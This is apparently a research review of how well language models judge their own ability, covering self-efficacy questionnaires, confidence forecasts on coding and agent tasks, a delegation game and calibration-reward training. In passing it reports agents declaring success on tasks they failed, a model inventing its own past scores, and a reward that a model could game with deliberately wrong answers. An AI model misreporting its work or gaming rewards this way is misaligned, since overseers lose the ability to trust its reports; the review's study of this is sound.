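Ten items with an average correlation of 0.5 give a Cronbach's alpha of 0.91. Jackson and colleagues found values from 0.785 (after the common-sense questions) to 0.915 (with no task), which most psychologists would accept as reliable. But alpha doesn't show why the items correlate. If some models reject all statements about effort and coping while others accept them, the first group will score low on most items and the second high. The items will then correlate well even if every model is equally able.

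Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, measured how much of this agreement comes from response bias, a tendency to choose one end of the scale whatever the item is about. Their method needs items that point in opposite directions. On a neuroticism scale, agreeing with "I worry about things" raises the score and agreeing with "I keep my cool" lowers it. Let $F$ be a respondent's average answer to the first kind of item, $R$ the average answer to the second, and $m$ the midpoint of the scale. Then

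$$\text{trait} = m + \tfrac{1}{2}(F-R), \qquad \text{bias} = \tfrac{1}{2}(F+R)-m$$

Suppose a model answers 4 out of 5 to both kinds of item. The midpoint is 3, so its trait score is 3 (neither anxious nor calm) and its bias is +1. The model would have scored 4 and looked anxious on a questionnaire that had only statements like "I worry about things".

Across 56 models and five personality traits, bias accounted for 81–90% of the differences between models, compared with 9–16% of the differences among 20,993 people. Models' answers appeared reliable on scales with few or no reversed items, with alphas of 0.85 to 0.96, but this apparent reliability fell to around zero on balanced scales. Larger models were only slightly less biased. Proprietary models were less biased than open ones, but still more biased than the average person.

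The General Self-Efficacy Scale has no reversed items. Its alphas in the ten-model study are no higher than those that Meyer and colleagues attribute to bias, so they are weak evidence that the scale measures self-efficacy. Bias can't fully explain the ratings, because the models rated some statements much higher than others, which means the content affected their answers. Meyer and colleagues also tested only personality and risk scales, so their findings may not apply to this one. Still, because agreeing with any item raises the score, the scale can't separate belief in one's ability from a habit of agreeing.

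### Does encouragement improve performance?

If a model had something like self-efficacy, encouraging it should increase both its self-rating and its accuracy, as Bandura's theory predicts for people.

In *Boosting Self-Efficacy and Performance of Large Language Models via Verbal Efficacy Stimulations*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) tried this by adding one of 18 short sentences to the prompt. Six were encouraging (such as "Your correct answer is much appreciated!"), six provocative (such as "Show me the right answer.") and six critical (such as "I'll be angry if you make more mistakes."). They tested three older models on 23 tasks. The next table gives average accuracy on the nine harder tasks and the change in percentage points from adding each kind of sentence.

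| Model | Original prompt | Encouraging | Provocative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 56.6% | +3.4 | +1.8 | +1.9 |
| LLaMA 2 | 23.6% | +2.7 | +3.4 | +2.7 |
| Vicuna | 22.7% | +2.2 | +1.5 | +1.9 |

All three kinds helped on average, including the insults, which is hard to explain by self-efficacy. Chen and colleagues report that encouragement raised GPT-3.5's self-efficacy score and criticism tended to lower it, yet accuracy rose in both cases.

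One task, tracking seven objects as people swap them, strongly affects these averages. GPT-3.5's accuracy on it rose from 20% to between 33% and 41%. Without that task, GPT-3.5's average gain is 2.2 points for encouragement, 0.1 for criticism and −0.6 for provocation. LLaMA 2 scored 2% on the same task with the original prompt and 12–15% with the added sentences. Random guessing among the seven options would score 14%, so LLaMA 2 probably failed to name a valid option at first and then guessed. That would be a change in how it formatted its answers, with no gain in ability or belief. Vicuna's gains hardly change when the task is left out.

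There is, however, some evidence that self-efficacy affects accuracy. Three of the 18 sentences clearly lowered GPT-3.5's self-efficacy score, and two of those were also among its three worst for accuracy. But the wording could have affected the self-rating and the answers separately, as almost any change to a prompt can. Testing this would require a neutral sentence of similar length, which the experiment lacked. Its significance tests also compared the 18 sentences with one another, not with the original prompt. The gains are therefore better evidence that these models were sensitive to wording than that higher self-efficacy improved their answers.

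### Questionnaires written for models

Researchers can also replace questionnaire items written for people with items written for models. In *Quantifying AI Psychology*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) doubted that a model's answers to the General Self-Efficacy Scale mean anything, so they replaced it with six statements about tasks that were difficult for models at the time. The tasks included getting real-time information, spotting errors in a user's request, handling images and other non-text data, and answering complex professional questions. The model rated its agreement with each statement from 0 to 100.

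The models also answered a reversed version of the questionnaire, with "can" changed to "cannot". A consistent model that gives 90 to one version should give about 10 to the other. Agreement between the versions was measured with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. GPT-4 scored 0.97 and four other models scored 0.88 or more. ChatGPT, Mistral-7B and Qwen-Turbo scored about zero, so their ratings depended on the phrasing and gave no usable estimate of ability.

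Li and colleagues then compared the ratings with replies to 930 realistic requests of the same six types, counting how often a model answered without admitting a limitation. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, rated its ability to handle non-text data at 10 out of 100 but answered 53% of such requests as if it could, often by inventing the content. It rated itself 0 for sensory perception but answered 52% of those requests as if it had that ability. GLM-4 rated itself 91 on non-text data but answered only 21% of those requests as if it could handle them. GPT-4's ratings matched its replies more closely on these two types of request, but it rated itself 71 on professional questions and answered only 1% of them without admitting a limitation.

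The comparison measures how confident the replies were, not whether they were correct. Even so, it is a reason to be cautious about relying on the questionnaire. If a clinic had asked Mixtral whether it could read a photograph of a rash, the model would have correctly answered "no", but it might then have invented a description when a patient sent one. The items are also still too broad for routing individual questions.

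### Do self-reports predict behaviour?

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) is the most thorough attempt at a questionnaire designed for models. Contreras wrote 300 items about behaviour that varies between models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. About half of the directly worded items were reversed. Twenty-five models answered every item 30 times, and the answers sorted into five traits, each with an alpha of at least 0.93. This is much more consistency than Meyer and colleagues found on balanced scales, which may be partly because Contreras kept only the 100 items that grouped most cleanly.

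To test whether the models' questionnaire answers matched their behaviour, Contreras collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests and had 151 people rate a sample of them on the same five traits. The average correlation between the models' self-descriptions and the human ratings was 0.09. For guardedness, meaning caution and readiness to refuse, it was −0.14, even though human raters and AI judges agreed fairly well about which models were guarded (0.63). Only verbosity had a sizeable correlation, 0.40, and even that is uncertain because there were only 25 models.

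Contreras also found that AI judges can make self-reports look better than they are. On responsiveness, a trait close to general helpfulness, self-reports correlated 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with human ratings. A developer who checked a model's self-reports against another model's ratings might therefore approve a questionnaire whose results agree poorly with human ratings.

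Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, reached a more favourable result by asking narrower questions. They asked about one behaviour in one setting, for example whether the model intends to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game, rather than whether it is cautious in general, as a standard personality item would. They tested 11 models on risk-taking, sycophancy (giving in to others' wrong answers), honesty (adjusting confidence appropriately) and implicit bias. For each model, they varied the settings and instructions and checked whether its behaviour changed along with its self-report.

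When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the narrow items had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour on the first three tasks, similar to results in people. The broad personality items had a correlation of at most 0.07 on any of them. For implicit bias, the correlation was −0.59. When a model reported a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes, its responses tended to be more stereotyped.

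A model's behaviour is easier to predict from its questionnaire answers when both are in the same conversation, because the model can read those answers and act to match them. When the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations, the correlation between self-report and behaviour fell from 0.47 to −0.07 for sycophancy. The models still described themselves in much the same way, but they behaved differently when they could no longer see those descriptions. The correlation for honesty fell less, from 0.67 to 0.53, which is encouraging for work on self-confidence because the honesty task was about confidence. But with all the tasks pooled, only two of the 11 models (Claude 4.5 Haiku and LLaMA 3.3 70B) still showed a clear positive correlation in separate conversations. Giving the models fictional personas made their self-reports steadier but did not restore the correlation.

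The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because Contreras compared models with one another on general tendencies, while Kocielnik and colleagues compared each model with itself on specific behaviours. A buyer cannot safely choose the more cautious of two models by asking each how cautious it is. But a developer may still learn something from a narrow question about the task, provided that tests in separate conversations have shown that the model's answers predict what it does. Bandura made a similar complaint about general ratings of patients' expectations almost 50 years earlier.

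### Rating the task just attempted

The narrowest self-reports concern a single answer. Bhattacharyya and colleagues had each model answer a question and then rate seven things from 1 to 10. Three concerned competence: how much effort the task took, how well the model understood it, and the model's ability. Another three concerned feeling or value: how pleasant the task was, the model's self-esteem, and the task's relevance to the model's goals. The model rated its confidence last so that this rating would not influence the others. The prompt did not explain what self-esteem or effort should mean for a language model.

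The tasks covered eight areas, including coding, mathematics, science and understanding people. For the three proprietary models, the best rating beat confidence by an average of 10.1 points of AUROC on standard tasks but only 6.7 on hard ones. For the nine open models, the average lead was 8.4 points on standard tasks and 8.9 on hard ones. A high effort rating counted as a sign of failure, and the ratings of feeling and value contributed little.

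Effort ratings worked best on questions that required reasoning, while ability and confidence ratings did better on questions of recall. A clinic might therefore use an ability rating when a patient asks which drugs contain ibuprofen, and an effort rating when the assistant has to work out a dose from a patient's weight and kidney function. Confidence and ability ratings almost always overestimated accuracy, whereas effort ratings were less prone to this and sometimes underestimated it.

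Adding ratings helps only if developers weight them properly. A plain average of all seven ratings predicted failure 7 to 12 points worse than confidence alone. A program that learned the weights from marked answers beat confidence alone by 5 to 17 points, with the largest gains for open models on hard tasks. Like Moon's threshold gate, such a program would probably need new marked answers when the questions change.

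A model may have learned that certain kinds of question are difficult and report more effort for all of them, which wouldn't require it to observe its own workings. When researchers pool many tasks, its ratings can score well by separating hard tasks from easy ones, even if they don't pick out the wrong answers within each task. Two results suggest that this isn't the full explanation. The competence ratings still predicted failure after the researchers controlled for an outside estimate of each task's difficulty, and larger models reported less effort than smaller ones on the same tasks. The reports therefore seem to depend partly on how well the model suits the task.

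Bhattacharyya and colleagues also moved the self-assessment to before the answer and let six models abstain on the hard tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 28% right when it had to answer everything. When it could abstain, its accuracy on the questions it answered was 32% with no instruction to reflect, 35% after it considered its confidence, and 39% after it considered the effort required. It also got better at choosing which questions to skip, so the higher accuracy wasn't just due to greater reluctance to answer. A combined measure of how many abstentions were justified and how many failures they caught rose from 0.32 with no reflection to 0.59 with reflection on effort.

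Gemini 3.0 Flash barely improved, from 52.4% to at most 53.2%. Its ratings after reflecting on effort and ability were more informative than its confidence ratings, but its decisions to answer or abstain depended little on them.

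## Behavioural experiments: predicting success and acting on the prediction

A model's confidence rating can predict failure and still have little effect on what the model does, as happened with Gemini 3.0 Flash. Experiments can test both whether a model predicts its success accurately and whether it acts on the prediction, by asking for the prediction and then giving the model a decision that should depend on it. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) did this in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* using programming tasks, where automatic tests check whether an attempt succeeded.

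### Forecasts before a single attempt

Barkan and colleagues' simplest experiment measured in-advance confidence on the 1,140 Python tasks of BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark. Each model read a task and estimated the percentage chance that it would solve it in one attempt. The researchers told the model not to solve the task yet, and warned that failing after predicting success would be a very serious mistake. The model wrote the code separately. Some newer models reason privately before they reply, so they could have solved the task before giving an estimate. The researchers switched this reasoning off, which made the estimates true forecasts but meant that those models were tested in a weakened form.

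Every Llama, GPT and Claude model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved. Most were still better than chance at distinguishing tasks they could solve from tasks they couldn't. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general ability rose, and discrimination (AUROC) seemed to improve, although most still discriminated less well than several Llama and GPT models. The Llama and GPT families showed no such trends, so a model that is better at programming isn't necessarily better at predicting its own success.

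### Nine contracts with a penalty for failure

In the second experiment, a model also decided whether to act on its prediction. It played a software contractor and received nine contract offers in a row. For each offer, it stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. An accepted contract paid $1 if the code worked and cost $1 if it failed, so the break-even chance of success was 50%. Earlier offers, code and results stayed in the conversation, and the prompt described a past failure on an accepted contract as a sign of overconfidence.

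To make each contract an even bet, Barkan and colleagues used 271 tasks that all the models had solved and 193 that all had failed. (They adjusted the set for two models released later.) They ran every possible pattern of nine solvable and unsolvable tasks, which gives $2^9 = 512$ trials. If a model accepts a share $h$ of the solvable contracts and a share $f$ of the unsolvable ones, its expected profit per contract in dollars is

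$$\tfrac{1}{2}(h - f)$$

A perfect forecaster earns 50 cents per contract. A model that accepts everything earns nothing, and so does one that declines everything.

GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 responded differently to their failures. GPT-4.1's AUROC improved slightly over the nine contracts, but the model kept accepting almost as many contracts and its profit stayed near zero. Sonnet 3.5's AUROC did not improve, but its estimates fell somewhat, its acceptance rate dropped to about the ideal 50% by the fifth contract, and its profit rose.

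A small example shows how a model can earn more without judging tasks any better. Suppose it faces ten contracts, five of them solvable, and ranks them like this from most to least promising (S for solvable, U for unsolvable):

S U S S U U S U S U

The model's estimates run from 98% for the first contract down to 80% for the last, in steps of two points. It accepts any contract with an estimate above 75%, so it takes all ten and breaks even. After some failures, every estimate drops by 14 points, and the range becomes 84% to 66%. The model now accepts only the first five contracts, three of which are solvable, and earns $1. Its ranking of the contracts hasn't changed, so its AUROC is still 0.64. It is still overconfident, with an average estimate of 75% against a true rate of 50%.

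The threshold of 75% matters here, because a model that accepted everything above 50% would still take all ten contracts and earn nothing. Barkan and colleagues found that the models did demand more than even odds. They grouped each model's decisions by its profit so far, and looked for the threshold that best separated accepted from declined contracts in each group. At the threshold $p_T$, accepting and declining should be equally attractive. If $u(w)$ is the value of having a profit of $w$ dollars, then

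$$p_T\,u(w+1) + (1-p_T)\,u(w-1) = u(w)$$

If $u(0)=0$ and $u(1)=1$, a threshold of 75% at zero profit gives $u(-1) = -3$, so losing a dollar counts three times as much as gaining one. Every model was averse to risk in this sense at every level of profit. This excessive caution is useful in an overconfident model because it partly offsets the model's optimism.

The thresholds correctly described nearly all the decisions, and the values worked out from them always rose with profit, as they should for a rational decision-maker. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models decided approximately rationally given their estimates of success, and that the estimates were the problem. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned to earn much more over the nine contracts, mainly by accepting fewer. Every model's average estimate stayed above 50%, even though half the contracts were unsolvable.

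This is compatible with Moon's finding that changing the threshold barely changes how often small models abstain, because the contracts always had the same stakes. The models' decisions fitted a stable threshold, but nobody tested whether that threshold would have moved if a failure had cost $3. The format also made consistency easier, since each model wrote its estimate and then its decision on the same line and could fit one to the other. The results therefore don't show that a model's confidence caused its decision.

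### Confidence during long tasks

Barkan and colleagues expected models to predict their own success better as they worked on a task and learned more about it. They gave ten OpenAI and Claude models 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, each of which involves fixing a reported bug in existing code. On each task, a model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command or a short program. It estimated its chance of success after each call and once more after submitting its work.

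The forecasts mostly failed to improve. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less so. Only four of the ten models had after-the-fact estimates that discriminated significantly better than their estimates after the first tool call. The Sonnet models' discrimination rose and then fell. Their confidence climbed quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which helped at first, but it also climbed slowly on tasks they went on to fail. Models with private reasoning, which this experiment allowed, did no better than the others.

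Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, ran a similar test with newer models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which requires larger changes to the code. One copy of a model did the work and another estimated the first copy's chance of success. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of the tasks, Gemini 3 Pro 22% and Claude Opus 4.5 27%. The table gives the AUROC of the estimates and the overconfidence in percentage points at four stages of the work.

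| Stage | GPT-5.2-Codex: AUROC | Over-confidence | Gemini 3 Pro: AUROC | Over-confidence | Claude Opus 4.5: AUROC | Over-confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% done | 0.53 | +32 | 0.49 | +65 | 0.62 | +31 |
| 50% done | 0.51 | +28 | 0.64 | +58 | 0.52 | +10 |
| 75% done | 0.53 | +12 | 0.64 | +45 | 0.52 | −10 |
| Finished | 0.58 | +38 | 0.51 | +55 | 0.55 | +34 |

Overconfidence shrinks as the work goes on and returns once there is finished code to read. The lower estimates partway through are of little use, because they are about as low for attempts that succeed as for attempts that fail. At the 75% stage, Claude's estimates are only 10 points too low on average, but their AUROC of 0.52 is close to chance. These estimates fell during the work, whereas the Sonnet models in the earlier experiment grew more confident. This may be because the earlier models were judging their own work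 in progress, while here a fresh copy was reading an unfinished attempt.

Estimates made before any work began were slightly better at separating successes from failures than those made at the end. The advance estimates had an AUROC of 0.62 for GPT, 0.64 for Claude and 0.53 for Gemini, which predicted success 99% of the time on average. They did better than the later estimates for all three models, but with only 100 tasks, none of the differences is statistically significant. In one task about a web browser's dark-mode setting, the advance estimate was 45% because the model would need to know an exact internal name that it couldn't look up. The copy that read the finished code saw a tidy solution and estimated 82%, but the code failed.

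Kaddour and colleagues also told the reviewing copy to look for bugs before giving its estimate. The share of failed attempts that got an estimate of 70% or more dropped from 72% to 45%. For GPT, the new prompt lowered estimates by 11 points on successes and 12 on failures, so subtracting a constant from every estimate would have worked as well. For Claude, estimates dropped by 8 points on successes and 16 on failures, and AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64. This suggests that looking for bugs gave Claude real information, although the difference could be due to chance. The more thorough review cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23.

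Agents also tend to report success when they aren't asked for a confidence estimate. *AutomationBench* (2026), which tests models on office work such as processing a batch of emails, found that Claude Opus declared success in 72% of the tasks it failed, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini in 91%. Often the agent had handled only some of the items in a list but wrote a summary as though it had handled them all. A clinic that let an agent send appointment reminders would need to check the list of sent messages, since the agent's final report would usually look the same whether or not it had sent every reminder.

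Long tasks can also make confidence look more informative than it is. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested two small Qwen2.5 models on household tasks in a text-based simulation. When the researchers pooled confidence estimates from every step, the smaller model's AUROC was 0.79. Before the first action, it was only 0.56, and the larger model's was 0.60. Failed attempts usually run longer than successful ones, so a score that simply falls with every step will have its lowest values mostly in failed attempts, even if the model cannot predict failure. Anyone who wants to use confidence to stop failing attempts early should therefore measure it at a fixed early step.

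### The Delegate Game

When a model states its confidence as a number, that number may reflect what a confident or modest assistant would typically write. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, avoided using such numbers by adapting a method from research on animals, which cannot report their confidence but can skip a trial when they are unsure. In the Delegate Game, a model either answers each question or hands it to a teammate, with the aim of getting as many right as possible as a team.

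The teammate is fictional. Before the game, the model sees 50 earlier questions, marked to show which ones the teammate got right, so it can work out how good the teammate is. It then plays with different questions, which it has already answered in a separate test. A model that can detect its own uncertainty should delegate the questions it got wrong in that test more often than the ones it got right. Ackerman ran the game with science questions and factual questions, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version.

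A model could also succeed by delegating whatever looks difficult. Ackerman therefore used partial correlation, which measures how strongly two variables are related after accounting for others. These other variables included the field and human-rated difficulty for the science questions, and the topic and type of answer for the factual questions. Ackerman also controlled for the question's length and its share of non-letter characters and, for models whose token probabilities were available, the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

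Across 17 models and four question sets, the highest partial correlation between correctness and the decision to answer was 0.3. Correctness therefore accounted for at most about 9% (0.3 squared) of the variation in that decision that the surface cues did not explain. More recent models generally did better, but few did well on all four sets.

Correctness is a harsh standard, because a model that is sure of a wrong answer has no internal doubt to act on. Ackerman's other measure was the entropy of the model's answer probabilities in the earlier test:

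$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is 2 bits when four options are equally likely and about 0.24 bits when one option has 97% and the others 1% each. For the best model, the partial correlation between entropy and delegation reached nearly 0.5. Part of the weakness lies in the probabilities themselves, which separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.5 to 0.75. Even a model that used them perfectly would often have chosen the wrong questions to delegate.

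General tendencies to answer or delegate also led to poor decisions. Nearly all the models delegated more to a better teammate, but some were very reluctant to delegate, even to one that had got all 50 questions right. OpenAI's models almost always leaned towards answering, while Grok 3 leaned towards delegating, even to a teammate that had got only five of the 50 right. Surface cues often misled the models as well. Several delegated factual questions with numerical answers more often, although they were relatively good at these.

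When Claude Opus 4.1 could explain its choices, it described its teammate's record fairly well but sometimes made up its own record. It had received no marks for its earlier answers, yet it claimed a score of 22% in one explanation, where it delegated, and 64% in another, where it answered. Such explanations are poor evidence of how it made its decisions.

Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 achieved complementarity, with a gain over the better team member of 5.4 percentage points on the science questions and 8.6 on the factual ones. Most teams did substantially worse than their better member would have done answering every question alone.

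The game still had an advantage over asking for a number, because stated confidence followed the surface cues more closely than delegation did and, in most cases, followed entropy less closely. Ackerman also tried a version without a teammate, in which the model could pass and the stakes were the same as in the contract experiment, with a point gained for a right answer and a point lost for a wrong one. Decisions to pass depended more than decisions to delegate on how hard the question would be for people in general.

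### Knowing oneself or knowing what is hard

Ackerman's controls remove what makes a question look hard to people, but not what makes it hard for language models in general, which a model might have learned without any access to its own state. The contract experiment has the same gap, because it used only tasks that all the tested models had solved or all had failed. A model could have chosen well by knowing what language models can usually do.

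Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested this with 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked each model to say yes or no to whether it could solve a given problem, then compared the models in pairs. Suppose Claude says yes and Gemini says no. If both know their own strengths, Claude should do better on questions like this. Differences in confidence were only very weakly linked to differences in success, and the link vanished once Moran and Whiting accounted for some models being more accurate overall. A model's confidence predicted another model's success about as well as its own.

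On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which ones were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said they could answer. Their confidence was also a poor predictor of performance once the researchers removed the questions on which all models agreed. The reasoning models were trying to solve mathematics problems before saying whether they could, which may explain why mathematics seemed to be an exception. Barkan and colleagues had switched off private reasoning to prevent such attempts.

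A yes-or-no reply leaves out a lot of information, and models that give the same reply may differ in how sure they are. Moran and Whiting found signs of this. On three of six benchmarks, a simple program that used surface features of a model's written reasoning about its confidence predicted success better than the model's own verdict did. Their result therefore applies most strongly to what models report, and leaves open whether better signals exist inside them.

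The distinction matters when the clinic chooses who should take over a case. An assistant that recognises which questions are difficult in general can still send them to the pharmacist. It helps much less in choosing between two language models, because both will tend to rate the same questions as difficult.

### Comparisons with people

People tend to be underconfident on easy tasks and overconfident on hard ones. Their confidence drops as questions get harder, but usually by too little. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) found that the confidence of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B responded to difficulty even less than people's.

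Xu and colleagues also told the models to answer as an expert or a layperson, or as someone of a particular race, gender or age. The models' confidence shifted in line with stereotypes, but their accuracy stayed the same. Many companies begin their prompts with such a role. If a clinic tells its assistant to act as an experienced pharmacist, the assistant may report higher confidence without giving better answers. More wrong answers would then pass a confidence threshold set before the change.

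Under their remedy, answer-free confidence estimation, the model sees the questions in one prompt and gives only its confidence, then answers them in a second prompt. Separating the two steps reduced overconfidence and made confidence more sensitive to difficulty. This fits the browser example, in which a plausible finished solution raised the estimate from 45% to 82%. A model that hasn't yet answered can't be swayed by its own answer, but it also can't lower its confidence after noticing a flaw in that answer.

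*Quantifying uncert-AInty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025, *Memory & Cognition*) compared people and models more directly, on tasks that included trivia questions and guessing what a hand-drawn picture showed. According to Barkan and colleagues, the models' confidence was typically about as accurate as people's or better, and many models were more overconfident after answering than before. The clearest difference was that people who had done badly tended to lower their estimates afterwards, while models often did not. GPT-4.1 showed the same weakness in the contract experiment, even though each failure was stated in the conversation.

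These comparisons cover only short questions. Barkan and colleagues had no human results for their programming tasks, so we don't know whether a programmer would predict success on them better than the models did.

### Newer models

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025, and some of their successors give better confidence estimates. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) measured accuracy, calibration error and Brier score for a range of models. A more accurate model can have a lower Brier score even if its confidence is no more informative, so the last column below gives the score each model would get by reporting its average accuracy $a$ as its confidence on every question, which is $a(1-a)$. A model's Brier score has to be lower than this for its confidence to add anything.

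| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 16.9 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 11.0 | 0.183 | 0.207 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 9.6 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 12.4 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 14.1 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 6.9 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
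| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 19.8 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 8.6 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 34.4 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro would have done about as well by giving the same confidence for every question, while their successors clearly did better than that. Sonnet 4.6 was slightly less accurate than Sonnet 4.5 but had a much better Brier score, so the gain came from better confidence estimates, not more knowledge. The trend that Barkan and colleagues saw in Claude models on programming tasks therefore seems to have continued, at least on questions. But progress is uneven, as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller and cheaper model, did far worse than a constant confidence would have. A human tester still had the lowest calibration error.

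Newer models can also be too cautious when they forecast how long a task will take them. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on tasks such as programming and web research, and found that they mostly overestimated the time they would need. People tend to underestimate it. Because the models were forecasting time rather than success, this result doesn't show that they have stopped overrating their ability.

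Some failures happen because the model misunderstands the task, and a better estimate of its skill would not prevent them. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests whether agents ask a person for help at the right times. In 71–73% of cases in one class of failures, GPT-5.4 planned around the wrong goal and then carried out the plan with high confidence. That confidence may have been justified for the task it thought it had. For example, a clinic's assistant that mistakes a question about stopping a drug for one about starting it could be justifiably confident in its answer and still give the patient the wrong advice.

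## Training experiments: teaching models to judge their own ability

The experiments so far tested models as released. Developers can also train a model to better judge its chances of answering correctly, usually by reinforcement learning. The model attempts each question several times, a program gives each attempt a score called a reward, and training then adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

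### A reward for honest confidence

For questions with checkable answers, the standard reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which encourages guessing just as accuracy grading does. The model's confidence doesn't affect the reward, so it gains nothing by reporting doubt. In practice, confidence rises during training. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained the open model Qwen3-8B this way and tested it on competition mathematics. Its average confidence rose from about 88% to above 98%, although it solved only about 40% of the problems.

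Developers can fix the incentive by subtracting a penalty that depends on confidence. The penalty should be a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the model reports its true chance of being right. The Brier score has this property. For one answer, it is $(q-a)^2$, where $q$ is the reported confidence and $a$ is the result (1 or 0). Suppose the clinic's assistant has a 70% chance of being right about ibuprofen. Its expected penalty is

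$$0.7(1-q)^2 + 0.3q^2 = 0.21 + (q-0.7)^2$$

The expected penalty is lowest, at 0.21, when the model reports 70%. It rises to 0.25 if the model reports 90% and to 0.30 if it reports 100%. If the penalty were the gap between $q$ and $a$ without squaring, the model could lower its expected penalty by overstating its confidence, from 0.42 for an honest report of 70% to 0.30 for a report of 100%.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined this penalty with the standard reward and called the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR):

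$$R = a - (q-a)^2$$

The first term is needed because a model trained with only the penalty could avoid it by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Under the combined reward, that answer scores 0. An answer that has probability $p$ of being right, and is given with confidence $p$, scores $p - p(1-p) = p^2$ on average, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true chance. Some proper scoring rules don't have this property. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, reported as such, scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, which is worse than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer.

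Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. They removed one or both of the paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They tested it on HotpotQA and on six other sets of questions about trivia, science, mathematics and common sense. Calibration error is in percentage points.

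| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Other tests: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 40 | 0.54 |
| Standard reward | 63.0% | 37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 46 | 0.50 |
| Standard reward, plus a second model that predicts correctness | 63.0% | 7 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 21 | 0.68 |

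RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. On the other tests, it preserved discrimination, but calibration error was 21 points, which Damani and colleagues acknowledge is still high. After training on math questions, however, discrimination, as measured by AUROC, fell from 0.67 to 0.60 on tests outside mathematics.

The model also wrote an analysis of its doubts before giving its confidence as a number, but this analysis explains only a small part of the gain. Asking the model with standard training for the same analysis lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA from 37 to 34 points. Removing the analysis from RLCR raised the error from 3 to 9 points.

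### Better versions of the reward

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that RLCR can improve calibration without improving discrimination. They traced this to the confidence values that models tend to report before training. In three open models, fewer than 5% of responses had confidence below 50%, and even wrong answers got high confidence. Reinforcement learning can reward only responses the model produces, and it reinforces a confidence value in proportion to how often the model already reports it. A model that almost never reports 40% therefore has little chance to learn when 40% is right.

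*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a lightly tuned attempt at training with an RLCR-style reward, which barely changed the model's stated confidence. Confidence stayed between 91% and 93% over 437 training steps, while accuracy varied from 69% to 81%.

Wang and colleagues address this by first warming up the model with supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example replies. To create the examples, the model answers each question 50 times. The target confidence for each answer is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and that answer's own score (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If 30 of the 50 answers are right, a right answer gets a target of 80% and a wrong one 30%. The examples cover all the target values equally, so the model starts reinforcement learning with a wide range of confidence levels.

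The warm-up improved results with all five calibration rewards tested. With RLCR, it lowered calibration error from 14.5 to 8.6 points on mathematics and from 31.2 to 18.2 on other subjects. AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.86 on mathematics and from 0.69 to 0.71 on other subjects. Reinforcement learning was still necessary, because the warm-up alone lowered AUROC on other subjects from 0.66 to 0.61. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) had the model rate its reasoning as well as its answer. Outside mathematics, Qwen3-8B's calibration error was 17 points with this method, compared with 22 with RLCR.

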